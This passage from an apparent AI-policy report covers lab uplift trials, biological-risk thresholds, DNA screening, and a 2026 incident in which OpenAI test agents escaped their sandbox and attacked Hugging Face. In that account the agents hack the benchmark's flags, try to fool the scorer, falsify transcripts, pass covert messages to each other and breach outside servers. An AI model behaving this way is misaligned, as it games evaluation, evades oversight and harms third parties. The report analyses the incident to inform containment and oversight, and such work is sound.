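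The result is compatible with AI being useless for this work, and also with AI multiplying the success rate by as much as 2.6. It is evidence against a very large effect, at least for models from that time.

Other measurements suggest that AI helped somewhat. The AI group succeeded at growing cells about six days earlier on average. The researchers later divided the work into 22 steps, and the AI group was ahead at 21 of them. A statistical model pooling all the tasks estimated that AI multiplied success at a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The researchers chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, which makes it weaker evidence than the main result.

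The participants' experience helps explain the gap between test scores and laboratory results. In 2025 OpenAI's o3 scored higher than 94% of expert virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of difficult practical questions. Members of the AI group could use o3, yet both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Video probably teaches hand movements better than text. The models also often gave wrong DNA sequences and materials for the assembly task, and a beginner could not tell they were wrong. People who used the models more did no better at growing cells than those who used them less.

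#### Why the result does not settle the matter for later models

The trial ended in August 2025, almost fifteen months before Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2. Newer models and specialised software can fix some of the kinds of failures participants had, such as wrong sequences. Hong and colleagues mention Biomni Lab, a biology system that makes far fewer errors in sequence analysis. People also get better at using AI, and these participants had only four hours of training in it.

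The work was easier than a real attempt in some ways, because participants had a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to find suppliers, avoid attention or combine the tasks into one project. But they could not ask a friend for help or study at home, and a determined attacker might keep trying for longer than eight weeks. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

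Their result is also weak evidence about experts. Experts already have the manual skill, can spot a wrong answer and know what to ask next, so the same model might save them weeks.

Most other studies have compared written plans. In 2024 the research organisation RAND found no statistically significant difference between attack plans that teams made with and without a language model. By December 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute had found that AI made non-experts nearly five times as likely to write a workable plan for rebuilding a virus. The system card for Anthropic's Mythos Preview describes two uplift trials, one on virology protocols and one on a catastrophic scenario. The British result is compatible with the Cambridge trial because writing a sound plan and carrying it out are separate steps.

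There is much less evidence on chemical weapons. According to *Section 2*, an online summary of the Mythos Preview system card, two experts in defence against chemical weapons tested the model and found it useful but said it offered no new insights. Two people's impressions are a weak basis for a release decision, though a mistake here would be less dangerous than one about a contagious pathogen because chemical precursors are already controlled.

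Laboratory trials also take too long for an ordinary pre-release review. The Cambridge participants needed eight weeks, and the results came out about six months later. A government that wants such evidence has to run trials continuously and judge each new model by how much it differs from the last one tested.

### Anthropic's two thresholds

Companies have to make release decisions while that evidence is still accumulating. Anthropic uses two capability thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it could functionally replace rare expert talent, which Anthropic considers the limiting factor in developing new weapons.

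CB-1 mainly concerns how many people could make weapons that are already possible, while CB-2 concerns new weapons becoming possible. A new weapon would be harder to defend against, because vaccines, detectors and lists of dangerous sequences all depend on knowing the threat in advance.

Anthropic treats its recent models as having reached CB-1 but has so far judged that none of them has reached CB-2. In June 2026, it called this a "much less clear judgment" for Mythos 5 than for earlier models, and thought that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. It still had some uncertainty about the CB-2 judgment for Mythos 5.1.

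Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, reports that the model differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and had several of the same weaknesses, which limited its ability to stand in for scarce experts. Anthropic released the model with the same expanded biological safeguards it had used for Fable 5 and Fable 5.1.

#### The judgment on Mythos 5.2

For Mythos 5.2, which came out on 9 November, Anthropic asked expert teams to use the model on two stand-in projects. One concerned bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria, and the other concerned rare earths. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes the main results:

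- Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for work done with Opus 5.5.
- Of the 32 participants, 27 thought they could not have finished within 16 hours without it.
- No report has yet scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility.
- The model overestimated how new its ideas were and cited literature that was only loosely relevant.

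These results support Anthropic's conclusion if CB-2 means replacing an expert, because the model lacked an expert's judgment. They are less reassuring about a state weapons programme, which may already employ people with good judgment and mainly want to save their time. A model could save such a programme months of work without reaching CB-2.

Mowshowitz, a commentator who reviews most major system cards, agrees that Mythos 5.2 probably stays below the threshold, but he asks what score would have put it above. Each model does a little better than the last, and he doubts that this way of testing would reveal a sudden jump before it happened. Someone may work around the models' characteristic failures, for instance by having a second program check their ideas. A model already on sale would then become more capable without a new release to review.

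This is a serious objection to any review done only once, just before launch. Testing again after release would partly answer it, though the value of retesting depends on whether the company can still withdraw the model or tighten its safeguards.

Others have criticised the thresholds for different reasons. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an independent assessment, points to Anthropic's dependence on labour-intensive tests. As far as the reviewers knew, Anthropic had added no new automated test for CB-2 since May. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, notes that Anthropic strengthened its safeguards for Mythos 5 partly because of CB-2, even though it judged that the model fell short of that threshold. The essay proposes warning levels between the two thresholds, based on which bottlenecks a model removes.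 These would suit officials, who could tie each level to a specific step, such as narrower access or more frequent testing.

Anthropic defines its own CB-2 threshold, runs most of the tests and decides whether its model has passed. Its *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists an update to the threshold among the changes to the company's policy. The update may well have been an improvement, but a government reviewer with a separate definition could catch a mistake that the company is badly placed to see.

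### Filters, and who gets past them

A threshold protects people only if it leads to a safeguard that works. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Fable has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations doing biomedical research can apply for Mythos.

The biology safeguards mainly burden biologists. In August 2026 Anthropic cut the number of biology requests that Fable 5 blocked by about 85%, because so many of the blocks were false alarms. It still blocked work with obvious dual uses, such as virology and toxicology, according to *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026). The size of the cut suggests that the original filter stopped several harmless questions for each one that worried the company. But people outside Anthropic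 can't easily tell whether the new filter blocks the right requests, and a public test would show attackers what it lets through.

Filters can also be missing where nobody expects it. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, reported that the company's biological classifiers were off for eleven months in exchanges with contractors who gave feedback on its models. Contractors are a much smaller and better-known group than the public, so the added risk was probably limited. Even so, the gap occurred at a company that takes this risk unusually seriously, and Anthropic downgraded its February verdict. An outside inspector might have found the gap sooner, but only with access to the company's systems, because testing the model alone could not have revealed it.

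Some evidence suggests that filters have stopped real attempts. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that it had blocked misuse that could have supported biological weapons, according to *Anthropic Says It Blocked Misuse of Its AI That Could Have Supported* (2026), an Associated Press report in Deccan Chronicle. A blocked request doesn't show how far the person would have got without the filter.

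If a model's weights are open, the developer's only lasting safeguard is to keep dangerous biological and chemical capabilities out of the model. Moonshot found that removing security material undid only a small part of the gain in hacking ability, which suggests this may be difficult. Biological capabilities may be somewhat easier to remove, because a model can be good at programming without knowing virology.

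### Screening DNA orders

Physical controls work regardless of which AI model an attacker uses, or whether they use one at all. The most discussed one in biology is screening by companies that make DNA to order. Customers send a sequence as text and receive the molecule by post, so someone could in principle obtain parts of a dangerous pathogen without access to a sample. To screen an order, the company compares the sequence with those of known pathogens and toxins and checks who the customer is.

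Suppliers of synthetic nucleic acids began screening orders on their own initiative. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces the practice to 2002, when researchers made poliovirus chemically and showed what synthesis could do. Federal guidance followed, and in 2024 the government published a framework for researchers it funds, under which suppliers vouched for their own compliance.

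On 5 November 2026 the White House replaced that framework with a stricter policy. Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* sets out its terms. Anyone who receives federal money for life sciences must buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the benchtop machines that make them, only from certified suppliers. To be certified, a supplier must:

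- screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the units of DNA and RNA) with software that NIST has verified
- verify its customers and report suspicious orders
- keep records for at least eight years

New benchtop machines must not run any job that verified software has not authorised, apart from limited offline use. NIST will also attack the screening systems to find their weaknesses. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose funding immediately and be ineligible for new funding for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole institution. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

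#### Where the policy stops

The policy applies only to those who take federal research money. A private laboratory, company or individual without that funding can still legally buy from a supplier that doesn't screen orders. Suppliers that screen bear a cost their less careful competitors avoid, which is why major American DNA manufacturers want a law that covers the whole market. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI have signed an open letter asking for the same thing, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). The DNA manufacturers' support is more persuasive because AI companies have an obvious interest in a rule that puts the burden on another industry.

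Congress has not passed such a law. Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced the *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026) on 29 January, and the Senate sent it to the Commerce Committee. The bill would require the Secretary of Commerce to write binding rules. The House has its own bill, and both will lapse if not passed before the current Congress ends in January 2027. The Nuclear Threat Initiative hopes for a combined version early in the next Congress. Assembly Bill 1864 would impose similar requirements in California.

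Biosecurity experts welcomed the November policy but listed more gaps, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), which relayed their comments from the journal *Science*. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology worried that a buyer could split an order among several suppliers, none of which would see the whole. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins pointed out that the rules don't cover the many benchtop machines already in use and that biologists can alter DNA without ordering it from anyone. Drew Endy of Stanford doubted that NIST would get the money to do its part in time. His worry is reasonable, since NIST also houses CAISI.

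AI also weakens screening. *It's not safe to leave biosecurity to the honor system*, an opinion article in the biology magazine The Scientist, explains that most screening systems look for resemblance to known threats, so they become less reliable when AI can redesign a sequence but keep its dangerous function. It concludes that screening must become compulsory and better.

Foreign suppliers are another problem, though perhaps a smaller one than it seems. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, argues that making screening a condition of access to the American market could lead foreign suppliers to screen without a treaty. The condition would have to be broader than the current policy, which gives a foreign company a reason to screen only if it wants customers with federal funding.

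### Pathogens, precursors and the Chemical Weapons Convention

Other controls protect the samples and ingredients. American laboratories that hold certain dangerous pathogens and toxins must register with the government, and staff need clearance to handle them. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reported that the administration added a policy on high-risk research in July 2026. As the director of the National Institutes of Health explained the policy, some research is too dangerous to do at all, everyone in biomedical research has a duty to look for risks and keep watching them, and scientists, their institutions and their funders will have to answer for how well they do this.

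The Federation of American Scientists' *Securing Cell-Free Biomanufacturing as a Strategic National Capability* (2026) describes DNA synthesis rules and export controls as the main regulatory safeguards against making harmful biological agents from scratch, but warns that authorities lack the capacity to enforce them as technical barriers fall.

Chemical controls are older and stronger. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, binds 193 states. Each must ban chemical weapons in its own criminal law, declare certain chemicals and plants, and admit inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. The convention sorts these chemicals, which include many precursors, into three schedules by how dangerous they are and how widely industry uses them. A group of exporting countries also coordinates export licences for precursors. Biology has no comparable system,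 because the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 did not set up an inspectorate.

Chemical controls can weaken too. In July 2023 Congress let the main federal programme for security at high-risk chemical plants expire.

#### Judging a thing by its purpose

Under the convention's general purpose criterion, every toxic chemical and precursor counts as a chemical weapon, whether or not it is listed in the schedules, unless someone intends it for a permitted purpose, such as industry, medicine or protection. The exception applies only "as long as the types and quantities are consistent with such purposes". The criterion therefore allows water companies to use chlorine to make water safe, but forbids chlorine intended for use as a weapon, as it was in the First World War.

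The drafters chose this approach so that the treaty would also cover chemicals not yet invented. AI rules similarly need to cover future developments, because a fixed list of forbidden topics or dangerous models soon goes out of date.

However, the criterion gives almost no guidance on releasing a general-purpose model. Every large developer intends its model for peaceful purposes and can point to millions of ordinary users as evidence. A ton of a rare precursor in a private garage is suspicious, but the number of copies of a model doesn't indicate their purpose, because one copy is enough for any use.

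The criterion is more useful for deciding who gets access. A company could check whether the kind and amount of help a customer requests fit his stated purpose. A vaccine laboratory has good reasons to ask detailed questions about the virus it studies, but fewer reasons to ask how to obtain materials without attracting notice. Anthropic's programme for verified life scientists could apply such a test, and an official inspector could check a sample of the decisions. The test would miss an insider whose requests all fit his job, and chemical controls sometimes fail in the same way.

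The relationship between the criterion and the schedules is also worth copying. Inspectors use the schedules to decide where to look, while the criterion determines what is forbidden. Officials could likewise use capability thresholds to decide which models to examine, without implying that a model above a threshold is a weapon or that one below it is safe.

### Small tools that frontier rules miss

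Some of the most relevant software is far less advanced than frontier AI. *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (Urbina, Lentzos, Invernizzi and Ekins, 2022) describes an experiment at a small American drug-discovery company. The company's model proposes new molecules and normally avoids toxic ones. For a conference on the security implications of new science, the researchers made it favour toxicity. In under six hours, on the company's own server, it proposed 40,000 molecules that met their criteria, including known nerve agents and many compounds that the software predicted would be more toxic.

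The researchers made none of the molecules. Toxicity predictions can be wrong, and making a predicted molecule in quantity still takes a chemist, ingredients and a workable method. The experiment is therefore weak evidence of a practical weapon. It is better evidence of a gap in regulation, because an ordinary company ran it before ChatGPT existed, with a tool that no frontier-model rule would have covered.

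Rules for frontier models apply according to a model's general ability, its training computation or, under Executive Order 14409, its cyber ability. A specialised tool may need a tiny fraction of a frontier model's computation and have no cyber ability. President Biden tried to allow for such tools in his 2023 order on AI by setting the reporting threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences a thousand times lower than for others, but President Trump revoked that order in January 2025. The current American definition of a covered frontier model would also exclude a frontier model with alarming biological abilities but unremarkable hacking skills.

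Licensing every specialised biological AI tool would be a poor remedy, because university groups write many of them, often publish the code, and could not afford a long review. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026), a Harvard report on biological security, makes separate recommendations for general-purpose models, biological data and biological AI tools. This separation makes sense because the best way to limit the risk from a small tool may be to control the hazardous data used to train it, or the laboratory that would produce what it designs.

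Most of these tools are hard to use without training, but a capable general model can run them for a beginner. A tester who examines a frontier model without them may underestimate what it can do with them, so government tests should include the tools.

### Classified knowledge, and what a delay can buy

Governments that once had weapons programmes, or have studied other countries' programmes, know which steps trained people failed at and which published instructions don't work. A company testing its own model usually lacks that knowledge, so it can see that the model gave a confident, detailed answer but not whether the answer would help someone make a weapon. Publishing a good set of test questions could help an attacker by showing which problems matter.

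A government laboratory can ask those questions in secret and have cleared experts grade the answers. Anthropic and the US National Nuclear Security Administration have already worked together on a classifier for dangerous nuclear questions. CAISI's agreements, which allow testing in classified settings, could support similar work on biological and chemical weapons. The case for state testing is therefore stronger here than in cyber, where private firms such as Irregular can find much of the danger.

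If secrecy prevents testers from telling a company's engineers exactly which answer was dangerous, the engineers may block too much or fix the wrong thing. Outsiders also can't check the result, so an official could use the classification to hide a weak or political judgment. Giving a few engineers at each company security clearances would help with the repairs, and an inspector with full clearance, independent of the testing body, could check the judgments.

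This knowledge is a much stronger reason to test models than to delay their release. A software company can repair a flaw within days of learning about it, but people can't be protected from a new pathogen that quickly, and defenders usually won't know which pathogen to prepare for. The international 100 Days Mission aims to have vaccines ready within 100 days of identifying a new threat. Even if it succeeds, developing a vaccine could take more than three times as long as the 30-day review in the earlier calculation.

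Physical controls also improve more slowly than models. The new DNA policy takes full effect about eleven months after Mythos 5.2 came out. Nobody has published a good measure of how far open-weight models lag in biology, but the lags for general and cyber ability are about two to seven months. If biology is similar, anyone may be able to download a model with comparable abilities before the screening rules are fully working, and delaying the American model by a month would barely change that.

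As with cyber capabilities, officials who ask for a delay should tie it to a task, such as fixing a filter that their testers have broken or putting the riskiest biological functions behind identity checks. These tasks can take weeks, and developers can release the model to everyone else in the meantime. Gronvall also wants more money for vaccines and hospital preparedness, which take longer but would also help against natural outbreaks.

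A delay can occasionally give physical defences time to improve. Researchers at Microsoft found that AI protein-design tools could rewrite the sequences of known toxins so that DNA screening software often missed them. They told the screening companies and held back publication while the companies repaired their software. When the work appeared in *Science* in October 2025, the updated systems caught about 97% of the designs most likely to keep their function.

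## Autonomous execution

The arguments about biological and chemical weapons start with a person who wants to do harm and gets help from a model. With autonomous execution, even an ordinary request can lead to harm that nobody intended, because nobody approves each of the model's steps. This happened in July 2026, when models that OpenAI was testing broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. OpenAI had never meant to release the model that carried out most of the break-in.

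### What the term covers

When a chatbot explains how to move a company's files to a new server, a person types the commands and can stop when something looks wrong. An agent given the same job logs in, copies the files, deletes the originals and reports afterwards, so a misunderstanding may destroy the files before anyone checks the work.

The same model can run autonomously or under supervision, depending on whether someone approves its steps. Approving every step is safer but soon becomes impractical. Suppose, for illustration, that a company runs 10,000 agents a day and each takes 1,000 actions. If each check takes ten seconds, the company needs about 3,500 people working eight-hour days to check every action. The company would instead have to check a sample, have other models check the actions, or require approval for only the riskiest steps.

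Autonomous weapons are a separate subject. They select and attack targets without a person approving the attack, and may need very little intelligence to do so. Some existing ones fly towards any enemy radar that switches on. Armed forces decide whether to use them, and the public release of a general-purpose model has little bearing on that decision.

Loss of human control means people can no longer stop or correct a system. An agent that works on a spreadsheet all night is executing autonomously, but its owner still has control if he can stop it and undo its changes. Autonomous execution makes loss of control more likely but is not the same thing, and some laws list loss of control as a separate risk.

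### How it changes the case for review

Most safeguards in the other domains screen people or requests. Companies vet partners, close suspicious accounts and train models to refuse harmful requests. These measures do little when an honest customer makes a harmless request but the model carries it out in a harmful way.

Small error rates also add up over long tasks. If each action has a 1 in 10,000 chance of going seriously out of bounds, an agent that takes 1,000 actions has nearly a 10% chance of doing so at least once. If 10,000 such agents run each day, about 950 of them will go seriously out of bounds. This assumes the agents are independent. Agents that can exchange messages may do much worse, because one agent's bad idea can spread to the rest.

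Autonomy also makes other dangerous abilities more useful. In AISI's cyber tests, the Astra models took over a simulated network without help, so an attacker would not have needed the skill to direct them. In biology, an agent that could send orders to a robotic laboratory might make up for some of the manual skill that the novices in the Cambridge trial lacked.

The danger an agent poses depends on its tools, its permissions, and the instructions and checks around it, as well as on the model. The same model can do far more damage with a company's passwords and a week to work than in a chat window. After the July incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model tries to compromise computer systems outside its task. In the company's preliminary experiments, the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and surrounding software that customers get. Officials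 who test a model in one setting therefore learn rather little about how it will behave in another, and customers assemble most of the settings after release.

### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI used ExploitGym to measure how well its models could attack software. In each of its 898 tasks, a model must turn a given flaw in a program into a working attack, and prove that it succeeded by retrieving a hidden piece of data called a flag. OpenAI tested the models without the safeguards in its customers' versions to see their full ability. The models worked on isolated computers with no direct internet access, but could install software through an internal service.

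The main model was an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work well with other agents. Only a few staff used it. It was about as large as GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI tested alongside it.

METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated with help from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. According to its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them apart. On 8 July, an agent stuck on an impossible task found a way to leave messages for others through the software service. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had used this message board, posting more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them had joined the attack on Hugging Face.

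The impossible tasks seem to have been a large part of the cause. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22%), yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. The agents had been trained never to give up, so when they could not complete a task, they looked for something else to try.

Between 10 and 13 July, the agents entered Hugging Face's systems using login details they had found on the public internet and flaws they discovered along the way. They ran commands on 41 of its servers and copied four private code repositories. In under 13 hours, they went from running commands on one server to administrative access to several groups of servers.

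Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did and announced it on 16 July. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company replaced the affected credentials, improved its alerts and told law enforcement. On 19 July, OpenAI's staff began investigating an alert about their own systems, and the next day they linked their agents to the attack. OpenAI (2026) told the public on 21 July.

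#### What the agents were after

The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and analysed about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning. One of them, Greenblatt (2026), writes in a short summary, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, that within four hours the agents had worked out how ExploitGym generates its flags, which let them cheat on any task by producing the correct flag.

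The agents believed that the automatic scorer would read their transcripts and fail any agent that had not used the intended flaw, so they spent days looking for ways to fool the scorer instead of handing in the flags. As METR understands it, OpenAI had not switched on any such check, so the agents could already have passed. METR inferred that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers.

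OpenAI described the motive a little differently, as an attempt to find or steal solutions. METR's version seems better supported because it draws on what the agents wrote as they decided to join, though METR had to rely on often unreliable AI models for much of the reading. On either account, the agents were trying to get a passing score. Nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face, and METR describes agents that joined despite recognising that the attack was outside their task.

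This is awkward for government review, since an official test also sets a model tasks and scores the results. The agents worked hard to falsify their own transcripts, and they succeeded in parts of about 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated, always on a small scale. They rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people rather than the scorer. Even so, government testers would be wise to keep records that the model cannot access.

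#### California's lawsuit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation in August and subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of September (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). He sued on 16 November.

California alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment, without proper oversight, and misled the public about its safeguards. The state also alleges that OpenAI told Bonta's office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but refused to give details of every incident (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). OpenAI replied that it had published a technical report, commissioned an independent one and notified the organisations affected. It said the state was singling it out over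 a problem that every major AI company has identified.

Bonta's case relies on general law. He accuses OpenAI of breaking California's Unfair Competition Law and of being a public nuisance, a claim more often made against polluters. He wants a court order against the practices, repayment of people's losses, and penalties of $2,500 per violation for each defendant. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by one defendant, the penalties would total $200,000, a very small sum for OpenAI. A court might count far more violations, but the order could matter more than the money because it could set conditions on how OpenAI tests its models.

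OpenAI's own chronology partly supports the claim that the attack was foreseeable. On 27 June a monitoring tool alerted staff to unusual activity, which they traced to an ExploitGym run that was using the software service as a message board. They decided they did not need to stop it. On 5 July OpenAI discovered that agents had gained administrator-level control of the service. It made repairs and restarted its cyber tests on 7 July, a day before the new message board appeared. In OpenAI's defence, its incident-response leaders did not know how significant the agents' messages were, and the agents later escaped through a previously unknown flaw.

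### Harm before release

A government review triggered by public release would have come too late to prevent the attack on Hugging Face. It would never have covered the main model, which OpenAI did not intend to release. Greenblatt attributes roughly 5% of the activity to GPT-5.6 Sol, and the main model was behind almost all of the rest.

The harm happened during testing before release. AISI had a smaller incident of its own that month, in which agents being tested acted against real people and organisations. A government that requires more tests of dangerous abilities with safeguards off therefore increases this risk unless it also requires better containment.

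Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) expected companies to be the first users of their own most advanced systems. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, they call this internal deployment and consider it a key source of both benefits and risks. *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes models from both companies getting out of internal tests and hacking other firms.

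By November, employees at Anthropic and OpenAI were arguing about the gap between their companies' internal and public models. Mills (2026) drew on more than two dozen sources for *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, which reported that many employees no longer believed their company's strongest internal models could be safely released. Both companies reportedly had models that were far more powerful than their public ones and had been hard to control in tests. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted training to stop. Staff were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Outsiders cannot check most of this, but Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, which accepts the main point.

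In the LessWrong essay *If it's not safe for the public*, Brinton used METR's data to roughly measure how far Anthropic's best internal models were ahead of its best public ones from late February to late September 2026. Their average lead was about five points on an index of capabilities. METR dated each internal model from the day most employees could use it, so the figure leaves out any earlier period when only a few researchers had access.

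In *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI*, written for the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute, Toh (2026) argues that legal safeguards must cover risky internal uses of advanced models as well as public releases. The July incident is strong evidence for this. Another reason to cover internal use is that a strict review at release gives a company a motive to delay release. The company could keep using the model to write code and do research, and officials would see less of it than before.

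The objection to covering internal use is that it is normally much less dangerous than release. The company knows its staff, can watch the model and can stop it at once, and many internal models are failed experiments that nobody outside needs to hear about. This is a good reason to limit the rules to the strongest models and to agents with wide access, but a weaker one for exempting internal use altogether. In July, a company with all these advantages took more than a week to discover what its agents had done.

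### The comparison with driverless cars

States already license one kind of autonomous machine, the self-driving car. In California, a company needs separate permits from the Department of Motor Vehicles to test the cars on public roads with a safety driver, to test them without one, and to offer them to the public. To carry paying passengers, it also needs permission from the Public Utilities Commission. The applicant has to state which roads and conditions its cars will drive in, show that it can pay for any damage they cause, and report crashes.

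The state can also withdraw permission. In October 2023 it suspended the driverless permits of Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, after one of the company's cars dragged a pedestrian whom a human driver had knocked into its path. Officials also accused Cruise of misrepresenting safety information.

In a more recent and narrower case, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways on 11 November 2026, as Fortune reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026). Several cars had entered a stretch of road closed for construction, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Waymo said nobody was hurt. It then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide but kept giving more than half a million rides a week on city streets.

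California could thus act on a near miss and withdraw permission for one kind of road. The US government's June order against Anthropic was much blunter in effect because it took both models offline for everyone.

Regulators can learn about the safety of driverless cars by counting crashes. In Waymo's own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026, its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. That distance is too short for a reliable comparison of deaths. In the United States about 1.2 people die for every 100 million miles of driving, so human drivers would have caused only around three deaths over the same distance. Even for driverless cars, then, the evidence is best for moderate and fairly common harm, while the case for reviewing frontier models rests mostly on rare and severe harm.

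A general-purpose agent lacks most of what makes California's system workable:

| | Driverless taxi | General-purpose agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Task | Carry people by road | Whatever the user asks |
| Place | Roads and conditions that the company names in advance | Any system the agent can reach |
| Accidents | Crashes, which other people usually see | No agreed definition, and the victim may not notice |
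| Comparison | Human drivers, per mile | Seldom any human record for the same work |
| Partial withdrawal | One type of road or one city | Possible only if the company can separate users and tools |

An agent that only approves insurance claims, or only adjusts the pumps in a water plant, is more like the taxi because it has a defined task and place, and someone can count its mistakes. A permit could work well for such agents, and the regulator that already supervises insurers or water companies could issue it. The permit would cover the agent's job and its access, and the company would need a new one if it gave the agent a different job. This does not help with a model that can do thousands of jobs, but it would reduce what officials need to settle when the model is released.

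California also requires companies to get the permit before they test self-driving cars, because the tests take place among the public. They don't need one to drive on their own closed tracks. AI companies have in effect treated their test environments as closed tracks, but in July OpenAI's agents got out of a test environment and onto other people's property.

### Proposed remedies

#### Review before internal use

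The most direct way to address harm before release is to review models earlier. But it is hard to decide when internal use begins, because a company saves many versions of a model during training and gives some of them tools long before most staff can use them. At OpenAI, the first warnings came during training. On 8 May an agent with an impossible spreadsheet task tried to break through the software service to reach the internet, and within days other agents were leaving one another notes there. Even a review before staff began to use the model might therefore have come too late.

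Officials could instead inspect the facilities where companies train and test their models, as governments do with laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens. An inspector would check whether agents can reach the internet through a shared service, who receives alerts at night, and who has authority to stop a run. This would take far fewer inspections than reviewing each version of each model, but the inspectors would need to be as good as the agents at breaking out of a test environment.

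Amodei has proposed requiring companies to wait, at first for 60 to 90 days, before using a newly trained model to help develop a more capable one. Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, would also require them to make the model available to the public during that time. Brinton similarly wants companies to use only released models in their research. Patel and Brinton hope that more people would then see how the strongest models behave.

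Their proposals would narrow the gap between what companies and the public know, but they don't distinguish the risk of releasing a model, which is mainly misuse by malicious users, from the risk of using it internally, which is mainly what the model might do by itself. A model that could help design a pathogen may be fairly safe when only vetted researchers can use it but unsafe when the public can. A rule that forced its release would remove the protection needed in the earlier domains. Giving outside testers access before release would provide some of the same scrutiny with less risk.

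#### Limits on permissions

An agent cannot damage a system it cannot reach, whatever its motives, and restricting access is a long-established practice in computer security. After the incident, OpenAI disconnected its test computers from the outside world and removed the software service from that environment.

OpenAI had already denied the July agents direct internet access, but they got around this limit through a service that the company had provided for a good reason. OpenAI concluded that it needs several independent barriers, so that a single unknown flaw does not open all of them. Government could require such barriers without judging the model. However, a tightly restricted agent is less useful, so companies will be tempted to loosen the limits as soon as a competitor does. A common rule would help reduce that temptation.

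#### Incident reporting

Requiring companies to report near misses gives officials a chance to act before a serious incident. OpenAI had at least three near misses between May and early July. In October, President Trump's task force said that developers must report security incidents, but the effect of this requirement depends largely on what counts as one. A company could honestly leave out a case in which an agent left a note for another agent, because the agent didn't break into anything.

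METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and allow deeper investigation of the worst ones, ideally by independent researchers, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR had already documented dozens of other incidents across all the major AI companies.

METR's own investigation shows the access a voluntary arrangement can provide, and its limits. METR took no payment, though it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. OpenAI handed over a large amount of material and twice invited the investigators back when they needed more. But it chose which dates they could examine and could remove any non-public information from the text. METR says the text notes every redaction that was important to its conclusions. The investigation did not cover the attack on OpenAI's own systems after 13 July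 or whether OpenAI's planned repairs would work.

Readers who discussed *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior* on LessWrong objected that the investigators could not run the main model and relied on another OpenAI model that had taken part in the attack. Several thought METR had done well within its limits. One suggested a law requiring companies to submit to investigation after a sufficiently severe incident, with investigators given access like that of the US agency that investigates air crashes. That would be a large improvement, since METR's access to the next incident now depends on OpenAI's goodwill.

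#### The ability to shut a model down

The proposed AI Kill Switch Act would require developers to be able to shut their systems down. This requirement is hard to argue against and should be easy to meet for hosted models, but it cannot apply to models with open weights.

OpenAI's ability to shut down its agents did not prevent the attack on Hugging Face. The company could have stopped them at any moment, but it did not know what they were doing until a week after the attack had ended. A shutdown ability is useful only if the developer monitors its agents well enough to know when to use it. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company now watches more closely what its agents write in their reasoning, which tools they use and what they do.

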